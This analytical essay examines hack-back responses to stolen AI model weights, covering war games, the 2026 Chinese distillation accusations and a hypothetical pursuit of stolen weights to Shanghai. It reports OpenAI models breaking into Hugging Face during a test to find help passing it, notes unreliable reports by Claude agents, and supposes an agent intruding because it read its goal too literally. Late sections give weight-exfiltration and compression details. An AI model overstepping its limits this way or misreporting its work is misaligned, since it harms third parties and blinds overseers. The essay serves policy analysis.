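In 2017, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a war game at the Naval War College in which private companies could hack back. About 125 people took part, including executives from utilities, banks and manufacturers, who ran fictional companies. The game lasted two days and had 66 planned cyber attacks, ranging from data theft to an explosion at a nuclear power plant. A hostile state was responsible for the attacks on the first day and a terrorist group on the second.

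Only the company that treated the city's wastewater hacked back. Schneider and colleagues mention this in passing, without describing the target or the result. Internal measures and public statements made up 67% of the actions by companies and by state and local governments, and requests for the government to retaliate or stop the attackers made up 1%.

The executives showed restraint even though the organizers had told them who was attacking. Real companies would usually be less sure who was responsible and perhaps more cautious. But the players also had little to gain from hacking back, because most of the attacks disrupted a service or damaged equipment that the company urgently needed to get working again. Exceptions included the theft of research worth millions from a software company. Hacking back cannot undo the theft of ordinary research once rivals have read it, but a developer might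 hope to delete stolen weights before anyone could run them.

In discussions, the executives did strongly favor offensive action by the government to weaken hostile hackers before a major attack. Players from the Defense Department and Cyber Command readily proposed both cyber and conventional retaliation, even though companies had hardly asked for it. If real officials behaved the same way, a developer that reported a theft to Washington might set off an operation more aggressive than the one it had in mind.

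The U.S. Naval War College ran another game in 2019 with more than 100 participants, including about 50 executives from finance and energy. This time a team of experts played the hostile state, Red, and could respond to what the others did. According to the college's *Defend Forward* (2019), Red began by spying on the government and infrastructure of its rival, Blue. The players representing Blue's government answered with cyber attacks on Red's financial and energy systems. Red made few further attacks on Blue's infrastructure, but by the end tensions had increased significantly in other areas.

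The executives supported operations to weaken Red's hackers but objected to attacks on infrastructure, which they expected to cause escalation more harmful than the original attacks. A hunt for stolen weights could fall into either category. A server that thieves rented to move the weights is part of their hacking operation, but the data center where they run the model may also serve banks and hospitals.

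### Why states have usually held back

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute the rarity of escalation to the nature of cyber operations. Because the attacker can deny involvement, the other government may not feel forced to respond. Hacking is also closely tied to intelligence work. A government that uses its access for an attack will probably lose that access, so it has reason to keep spying instead. The Lonergans make a narrow exception for operations against nuclear command systems, where they see a greater danger of escalation.

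Deniability could also help limit escalation after a developer's intrusion. If a Chinese ministry discovered the intrusion before it became public, the ministry could keep quiet and take its time responding, especially if it did not want to admit that the stolen model was on its premises. That would be harder if the company or the White House announced the operation.

Concern about losing access would restrain a developer much less than a government. A government that deletes a file may give up years of spying, but a company that wants only its weights has little other use for the access, so it would be more willing to do something destructive that reveals its presence.

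War on the Rocks points out that cyber operations seem less serious to both the attacker and the victim because they are generally less destructive than physical attacks. This makes each operation less provocative but may also encourage more of them. For example, a company that would never sabotage a building might be willing to delete a file.

These explanations all fit calm periods better than the crises that worried Healey and Jervis in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that surveys and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute for a real confrontation between great powers, so the evidence cannot easily show whether restraint would last through a crisis.

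Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes several ways in which hacking during a conventional war could lead a state to believe wrongly that its nuclear forces were under attack. The state might mistake spying for sabotage, malware might accidentally spread into its nuclear systems, or it might blame its opponent for a third party's operation. An AI developer could be that third party, particularly if it followed its stolen weights into a network that the Chinese military also used.

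### Private intruders, AI laboratories and AI agents

The research is fairly good evidence that a developer would not start a war by briefly entering a foreign server during a calm period. It is much less useful for judging what would happen if the developer deleted a valuable model, or how the foreign state might punish the developer without using force.

Scholars of nuclear weapons face a similar shortage of cases. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a May 2026 interview in the Texas National Security Review, a researcher describes using the plentiful data on ordinary cyber operations to think about nuclear risk, for which data is scarce. The researcher criticizes the older habit of comparing cyber attacks to Pearl Harbor, which draws attention to worst cases or unlikely events. The same approach to data is reasonable for stolen weights, as long as the cases are similar in the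 ways that matter.

The surveys and games described above mostly concern attacks by states, and none tests how a government would respond to a foreign company that entered its networks. Officials might treat the company as an ordinary criminal and prosecute its staff. They might also find it a convenient target, because punishing a company is less dangerous than attacking the United States. Researchers could test fairly easily whether the intruder's identity matters by describing the same intrusion to everyone in a survey, but telling half that an American company did it and half that the US military did.

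The value of the target matters too. Most recorded incidents involved spying or limited disruption, while the 2023 study dealt with nuclear command, perhaps the most sensitive target a state has. A frontier AI laboratory probably falls in between, but none of these studies measured where Chinese or American leaders would place it. In the 2017 game, players ranked defense companies among the sectors least likely to have suffered a national security incident. They might judge the theft of a frontier model differently now that the White House has promised to protect American AI.

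The stakes could affect the company's behavior as well as the other government's. In the nuclear game, among teams that had only an exploit, the share that used it rose from 45% in the first scenario to 82% in the second. A developer that believed its stolen model could soon help someone build a weapon would similarly be more tempted to act before it was sure of its evidence.

The war games are an even less certain guide when AI agents are involved, because the players were people whose colleagues could restrain them. On one team in the nuclear game, the player acting as head of government wanted to use nuclear weapons, and the others voted that player out of office. An AI agent searching a network might go from reading files to deleting them before anyone could object, unless the company required it to pause for approval.

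Some war-game teams that feared a cyber attack on their nuclear command handed launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or planned to automate it, so that the enemy could not stop them from retaliating. A developer afraid of losing its only chance to reach a stolen model would have a similar reason to let its AI agents act without asking. The agents could also make the developer more overconfident. If their reports were as unreliable as some of Claude's in the 2025 espionage campaign, the developer might believe it had deleted the last stolen copy when it had not.

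## How AI companies traced copying by Chinese firms in 2026

No AI developer is known to have broken into a foreign network to recover a copied model. The closest case began in February 2026, when three American developers disclosed that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale to train rival ones. Two of the three blamed particular Chinese companies. They relied mainly on their own records, and within seven months US agencies were making the same accusation.

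### The accusations

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories had evaded its regional restrictions as well as broken its terms of service.

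DeepSeek sent Claude few requests but chose them well. It asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which is valuable training material. It also had Claude grade answers and write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model but did not name a culprit. The three laboratories that Anthropic named had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

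In June, Anthropic accused a much bigger company, Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic alleged that operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen", its AI laboratory, had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. This accusation was larger than February's but had less public evidence behind it, since Uren mentions none tying the accounts to Alibaba.

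By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Tracing a copier from the developer's own records

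*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the available clues into four kinds: what a customer asks for, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time.

A single request for an expert data analysis with the reasoning fully explained looks harmless, but if hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, someone is probably collecting training data. An AI developer can then check whether the accounts share a payment card, a billing address or a range of internet addresses, and whether they take turns sending requests. Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronized traffic among the DeepSeek accounts.

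These clues can link accounts to each other without revealing who controls them. Anthropic relied heavily on metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to identify the laboratories. It said it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

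All of this was lawful, because Anthropic could watch the activity on its own systems, as with the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in each attribution and wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But its post only describes the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the metadata. Metadata can also show that a laboratory's employee used Claude without showing why. US agencies later reported that MiniMax had used Anthropic's programming agent for ordinary software work as well as distillation. The repeated prompts are better evidence of copying, because ordinary programming does not require asking nearly the same thing tens of thousands of times.

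The market for access makes attribution harder. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes a Chinese gray market that sells access to American models at 70 to 90% below the official price. Its suppliers register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Customers, who include professors, students and hobbyists, send their questions through "transfer stations", which hide where the questions came from. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so a single account could be carrying questions from both a laboratory and a student.

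Some transfer stations also sell records of their customers' questions and answers to companies that train models. A laboratory that buys these records does not need to contact the American developer, so the developer's logs would show the reseller or its customers instead.

The three laboratories may have used similar methods because they bought access from similar gray-market resellers. In its paper, CNAS suggests a different explanation, that the campaigns were "possibly coordinated."

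Developers do not see every request made to their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the models' developers. A copier can also split its requests among several providers so that each sees only some of them, and privacy commitments and legal limits make it hard for the providers to combine what they know.

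### From company records to a federal advisory

Congress and the White House both took up the matter in April. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The bill describes the extraction of model capabilities by "entities of concern" as a threat to national security and would direct the government to identify, punish and deter those responsible. It was still proposed legislation in June, according to CNAS.

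The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Anthropic had used the phrase "industrial-scale" in February. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the administration promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the perpetrators accountable.

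The State Department then told American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent Beijing a formal complaint. Its cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic had accused the same three laboratories two months earlier.

The administration was less willing to punish anyone. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Trump was preparing to visit Beijing in May. In mid-June Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had been due to go on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid increasing tension with China.

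On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This was a cautious charge, because awareness alone would not make the copying an act of the Chinese state.

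The advisory also appears to contain an error. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them, but those came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may only have given the wrong dates, since DeepSeek kept updating V3, but a Chinese spokesperson could use the mistake to dismiss the rest of the advisory.

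Their claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is also hard to verify. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of those exchanges, or at most about 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. The comparison works much better for MiniMax. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit properly would mean training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without them.

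It is unclear how much of the advisory rests on the government's own intelligence. The agencies listed models from four competing developers, so they probably combined information from several companies. They said Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published two days later, mentions one distillation case involving the company's most advanced models. This matches the agencies' claim, but it is not independent confirmation if Anthropic was their source.

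The developers persuaded the government without hacking back. The advisory came less than seven months after Anthropic's first post, while the indictments came 15 months after Mandiant's report on Unit 61398. A developer that broke into DeepSeek's servers might have found the copied answers in DeepSeek's training data, which would have been stronger evidence than metadata. But it would also have committed a crime and given Beijing a stronger complaint than any it has made so far.

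### Beijing's replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. By September Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Such restrictions would harm Chinese companies far more than an accusation.

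Beijing has not publicly retaliated for the accusations. Just Security expects that if Washington imposed serious penalties, China's most consequential option would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before, because American AI laboratories have little business in China to lose. Those restrictions would mostly hurt American manufacturers that had nothing to do with the dispute.

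Chinese officials could also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because these developers trained their own models on material taken from the internet, often without permission. The developers can answer that they did not use fraudulent accounts to get it, but authors whose books went into the training data may not see much difference.

### Bans, hidden reasoning and altered answers

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, which copiers often exploited. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning and show only the final answer. A foreign government could hardly call any of this sabotage, since a company is entitled to turn customers away or sell them less.

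The three agencies advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make copying less worthwhile. In *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, Hsiao (2026) called this the most striking recommendation and noted that the developer would not tell the user about the changes.

An altered answer could be vaguer than usual or wrong. A vaguer answer just gives the copier poorer training material. But if a developer deliberately returned code with a hidden flaw, a Chinese laboratory might train its model on thousands of such answers, and a hospital might later use that model to write software. Beijing could reasonably call this sabotage, even though the developer had only answered questions on its own servers. Mandiant's lawyers rejected a similar idea, which was to hide malicious documents among the files that Chinese hackers were stealing.

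American officials have made such a charge easier to believe. In April Kratsios wrote that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the integrity of their models (Ticong, 2026, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*). He was warning about what distillation leaves out, but after the September advisory, a suspicious reader in Beijing could take his words as a threat. The advisory was a recommendation, not an order, so a developer that followed it would not clearly be acting for the United States under international law. Chinese officials could still quote it.

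Altered answers might also mislead ordinary users instead of the companies copying the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such defenses. A student who reaches Claude through the same transfer station has no comparable way to check, and could rely on a bad answer that a company would have discarded.

### Whether the response can work

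Uren thought the information sharing and best practices in the April plan resembled the ineffective measures Washington had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. By July he was more pessimistic, arguing that the gray market was too profitable to dismantle and would adjust to anything short of an outright ban. The US government had briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Uren thought these probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

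American developers tightened access after DeepSeek's early distillation, but a House committee found that Chinese users kept getting in through proxies and resellers, ASIS International reported.

To deter copying, Just Security proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then cutting them off from American cloud computing and sanctioning the individuals involved, and finally barring the companies from the American financial system if the copying continues. Prosecutors could also charge the copiers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for using false credentials to get around access restrictions, but they would struggle to arrest anyone in China.

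The first of these steps has a poor precedent. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, yet according to the September advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The list restricts American exports to Zhipu but does not stop it from buying access through a reseller that hides who the customer is. Uren would prefer tighter controls on advanced chips, which Chinese laboratories need for training whether or not they copy other models.

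The best evidence that technical defenses can help came in October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods had reduced the amount of data copiers were extracting by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. The company told reporters that fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests triggered the defenses. If copiers can no longer extract Claude's reasoning, the records that transfer stations sell should also lose value, which would weaken Uren's argument about the gray market.

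But Anthropic called this early evidence, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Copiers can still learn from final answers, such as the working code MiniMax sought. They adapted to earlier defenses within hours or days, so a result from the first weeks may not last.

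## An AI company follows its stolen weights abroad, a hypothetical case

A developer whose weights had been stolen would have a file to look for, unlike the American developers that traced distillation, and might have a trail to follow. No company is known to have had to decide whether to pursue a stolen frontier model, so the following case is invented.

On a Friday night, hackers use an employee's password to copy an American developer's newest, unreleased model to a rented server near Amsterdam. The hosting company does not know what it is storing. The server then sends the file to an AI firm in Shanghai. Private investors control the firm, but a state fund owns part of it and the police are among its customers. The developer notices the unusual traffic on Saturday morning. Its logs show the Amsterdam server's address but not where the file went next.

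### How long the theft takes

Suppose the model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours.

Compression can greatly shorten the time it takes to steal a model's weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models much more than companies normally do, because a thief can accept a file that works badly until it is repaired with further training. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to about one. After retraining on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data, the model scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test,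 compared with 56.5% before compression. They estimate that models could be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100.

Those ratios start from two bytes per parameter, so the invented one-byte file would shrink by only half as much.

| How the thief stores a trillion parameters | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
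| One bit each | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 0.16 bits each | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 27 minutes |

The last row is speculative. The evidence for such extreme compression comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not how well it worked. A seven-billion-parameter model also lost more performance than the small one. At 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, but it received only a twentieth as much retraining. A well-funded firm could afford much more retraining.

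Compression makes an even bigger difference to a thief who has to stay hidden. Brown and colleagues also imagined someone smuggling out a model about the size of GPT-4 inside its ordinary answers to 200,000 fake accounts, with stolen data making up a tenth of each answer. On their assumptions, the theft would take about 6,000 days if the answers were only text. If the developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing each day, the thief would have about a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the model 32 times would cut the theft to about 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed model would take less than four days. The daily chance of detection is a guess, but compression would help the thief under any reasonable guess.

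Government approval would be slow by comparison. The August program requires a check for conflicts and written approval, and the Justice Department must review any questions of international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, compare the check for conflicts to the Obama-era process that Trump scrapped in 2018, and suggest the administration may have accepted a need to move more slowly. There is no public deadline for a decision, and DiMolfetta reported that officials were still filling the program's leadership posts in October.

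Even if everyone worked through the weekend and approved the operation within 24 hours, every transfer in the table would finish first. The developer also loses the hours before it notices the theft. The best practical argument for letting its own engineers act alone is that they could start within minutes, but they would usually be late too, because the server in Amsterdam can forward the data to Shanghai as it arrives. Slowing the theft would therefore help more than a faster pursuit. Brown and colleagues consider a strict limit on how much data a server can send out one of the simplest and most effective defenses.

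### Testing a suspect model

Some months later, the Shanghai firm launches a chatbot that seems similar to the developer's. If the developer had trained its own model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase, it could test the chatbot with that phrase. A model distilled from ordinary answers would be unlikely to give that reply, so a match would point to stolen weights.

If the firm published its model's weights, the developer could also look for a watermark. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by slightly changing a random selection of its weights. The message can record when and from which server a copy was taken, which could show the developer where its security failed. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. But they did not test deliberate attempts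 to remove it. A thief who had compressed the model might retrain it on hundreds of times as much data, which could damage the watermark.

Questioning a public chatbot is normally lawful and needs no federal approval. The developer would be acting on its own, and the firm would see only a customer typing an odd phrase. But if the firm did not accept American customers and the developer used false names, the developer would be doing on a tiny scale what Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of doing to Claude.

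The test does not recover the stolen weights, and it works only if the firm lets outsiders use the model. A firm that stole an unreleased model to speed up its own research would have good reason to keep it private.

### Reading a beacon

Suppose the developer had hidden a beacon in the software stored with the weights, and on Monday it reports an address in Shanghai. The developer now has a lead that was not in the server logs, but it still does not know whether the address belongs to the final recipient or to another hijacked machine. The developer learns nothing if the beacon never reports.

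American law on beacons is unclear, and the program does little to change that. The White House memorandum requires procedures that let companies continue "other lawful defensive cyber operations" on their own, but it does not specify whether these include beacons. If the developer planted a beacon on its own initiative, that would be a private act. The firm's technicians would see an unfamiliar program contacting an American address, as spyware does.

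### Entering the rented server

Quick action could achieve the most at the server in Amsterdam. Its logs might show where the file went, and if the transfer was still running, someone could stop it. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it, so stopping the transfer halfway could defeat the theft.

The developer may not need to break in to do this. It could call the hosting company, which might disconnect the server within minutes and agree to preserve the logs. If nobody answered, the engineers would be tempted to break into the server without permission, which would be a crime in the United States and the Netherlands. If they did, the Dutch police would have two foreign intrusions to investigate and might struggle to tell which intruder had deleted what.

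The federal program could in principle cover this step, because officials will presume that unidentified thieves are not working for a government. But the developer would have to be a Participating Company or hire one. It could not offer to do the work for free, because, as Cooper and Chertoff point out, the Antideficiency Act generally bars federal employees from accepting voluntary services.

If the developer entered under a federal contract rather than on its own initiative, the entry would be an act of the United States. The contract would give the developer only limited protection. In *Fluor v. Hencely*, as Cooper and Chertoff explain, the Supreme Court held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not specifically order or authorize. If officials approved reading the logs and an engineer also deleted another customer's files, that customer might be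 able to sue the developer in an American court.

### Entering the firm's network

Inside the Shanghai firm's network, the developer could find out which machines held the model, whether the firm was already using it and perhaps who else had received it. That information would be valuable to American officials even if nobody deleted anything. But entering the network would be a crime under American and Chinese law.

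The firm's state investor and police customers would not by themselves protect it from the federal program, because they don't make it wholly operated by the government. But the program covers only groups that commit cyber-enabled crime, and a firm that bought the file from hackers might not have hacked anyone. Even if the firm were eligible, officials could refuse for diplomatic reasons, and an administration that held back sanctions to avoid increasing tension with Beijing probably would.

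The developer's intrusion would count as an act of the United States only if the government had directed or controlled it, but that distinction would mean little to the firm's security staff. Most of them might not know that the model was stolen, because their managers could have told them that the firm had trained it or bought a license. They would see an American rival searching for their employer's best model on a network that also served the police. As with Volt Typhoon, they could not easily rule out that the intruder was preparing for sabotage.

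### Deleting or corrupting the copy

Once the firm has the whole file, it can make copies faster than any outsider can respond. Machines in a large data center often exchange data at 100 gigabits per second or more. At that speed, copying 1 terabyte takes 80 seconds. A version compressed to 125 gigabytes fits on an ordinary memory card, which someone can store offline.

The developer can confirm that it deleted a particular file on a machine it controls, but it cannot confirm that no other copy exists. If a search of the network finds no more copies, there may be none, or the rest may be offline, encrypted or in another building. Suppose there are ten copies and the developer has an independent 90% chance of finding each. The chance of finding them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The developer would not know whether it had found them all, because it would not know how many there were.

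Even a confession or an inspection would not prove that every copy was gone. The firm could show inspectors an empty server while an employee kept a copy without the managers' knowledge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar theft by a foreign power. It concluded that weights cannot be "unreleased" and that the US government would have few options afterwards, and it recommended putting most of the effort into prevention.

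Deletion could still delay a firm that had not yet made a backup, but the developer could not count on this, and a firm with a backup could resume work within hours. The firm would see the deletion as an attack. The developer would be committing a crime unless it had federal approval, in which case the United States would have destroyed data in China.

The developer could instead change some of the weights so that the model kept running but gave worse answers. This might do more damage than deletion, because the firm could waste months before it noticed. But the firm could also find the change immediately by comparing the file with a backup. If hospitals were already using the model, bad answers might injure patients, and the program's directors may not approve an operation that is likely to cause serious injury. Corrupting the weights is also much harder to justify than deleting them, because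 secretly making a working system unreliable is sabotage, while a developer that deletes its weights can say it was taking back its property.

### What AI writers expect states to do

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a theft much like the hypothetical one. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They use an insider's credentials to take the model in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. An AI system that monitors the traffic detects the theft, the company's leaders tell the White House, and the president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company.

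The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a zone disconnected from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent puts the stolen model to work. OpenBrain only reports the theft and does not hack anyone itself, but the theft still leads to a military confrontation.

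Critics of *AI 2027* have mostly attacked its pace. The scenario itself allows that events in 2027 could unfold up to five times faster or slower, and a July 2025 update pushed the median forecast for a key milestone back by a year and a half. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that the leading AI grows enormously more powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. That criticism does not apply well to the theft, because China's defenses hold there. A more relevant weakness is that a story can show how a theft might lead to a confrontation but not how likely that is. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project scenario, also has China stealing the weights of Agent-2, but it reuses the same companies and is not independent support.

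*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It predicts that a state that sees a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If every major power knows this, none can safely make such a bid. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

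Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of severity. It runs from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to possible physical strikes. They want states to clarify the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for a larger one. Stealing a file is closest to espionage, while deleting one is closer to sabotage, so a developer that responded to the theft of its weights by deleting the stolen copy might seem to have moved up the ladder.

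Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so it is unclear what should trigger an attack. Sabotage may be hard to attribute and may fail, since the victim can rebuild a data center or train elsewhere. It could also escalate the conflict severely, and they note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

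Another critique, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), argues that the arrangement is stable only if rivals can see one another's projects clearly and can still sabotage them. Security would have to keep out criminals while remaining weak enough for foreign governments to get in. That would be an odd requirement to place on a developer that has just lost its weights. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can monitor progress and interrupt it in time. A theft weakens that assumption because destroying one country's project would still leave the other with a copy of the model.

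Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states will feel the impulse to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a reasonable argument for preparing rules, but it does not show that the rules would hold in a crisis.

### Whether pursuit would deter theft or look like sabotage

The case for pursuit is that a thief who expects it has to take precautions that limit how the stolen model can be used. The Shanghai firm might have to keep the model off the internet, restrict it to a few trusted employees and give up selling it to the public. If every stolen model were this hard to use, fewer companies would pay hackers to take one. A firm with honest customers that wants foreign investors would have the most to lose.

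A state that wants the model for secret research would lose much less, because it would keep the model offline anyway. It would also know that the developer could never be sure it had deleted every copy. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders wonder whether to steal a model at once or wait for a better one. They hesitate because OpenBrain would improve its security after a theft and they might not get a second chance, not because they fear retaliation.

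Another, less obvious objection comes from the theory of mutual sabotage. A reader defending it in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. If so, deleting the stolen copy would widen the gap again. Officials in Beijing who accepted the theory might conclude that the United States wanted to hold China back before making its own bid for dominance, and that the AI firm in Shanghai was only the first target. They could reach that conclusion even if the developer cared only about its property.

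They would have to be quite sure of the theory to act on it, and deleting one file does far less damage than wrecking a data center. But if an American official had recently threatened to sabotage Chinese AI projects, the developer's intrusion would look like that threat being carried out. Pursuit is therefore most likely to deter commercial thieves, and most dangerous against a state that already fears sabotage.

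### An intrusion that nobody ordered

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards for the test. The models were looking for information that would help them pass, according to Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

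The incident shows that one company's AI can break into another's network without anyone at either company intending it. In the hypothetical case, engineers might tell an AI agent to study the logs from Amsterdam and find the file. If the agent took that goal too literally, it could break into the Shanghai firm's network, where the file is. A federal contract would give the company little protection. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that evades its limits is by definition operating outside government supervision, which could create significant liability.

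The incident also makes it more believable that an intrusion was an accident, which makes that excuse more useful to a developer that intruded on purpose. OpenAI and Hugging Face could work together to fix the flaws, and OpenAI supported a joint investigation. But a Shanghai firm holding a stolen model would be very unlikely to invite the developer to inspect its servers, and Chinese investigators would have little reason to trust records that the developer had selected.

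### Alternatives to pursuit

The developer could report the theft to the FBI on Saturday morning. American police could then use the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members include the Netherlands but not China. Each member keeps a contact point open at all hours, and members can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. Such a request would probably be too slow to stop the transfer, but it could save the logs as evidence, which the developer might damage by breaking in. Reporting is also risky because the developer cannot control what the government does with the information, as *AI 2027* illustrates.

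Prosecution would work best against anyone the police can reach, such as an employee who had sold the password. In 2024 American authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. The managers in Shanghai would be safe from arrest as long as they stayed out of countries that might extradite them. Charging them would still make some of the evidence public and give the firm's foreign partners a reason to stop working with it.

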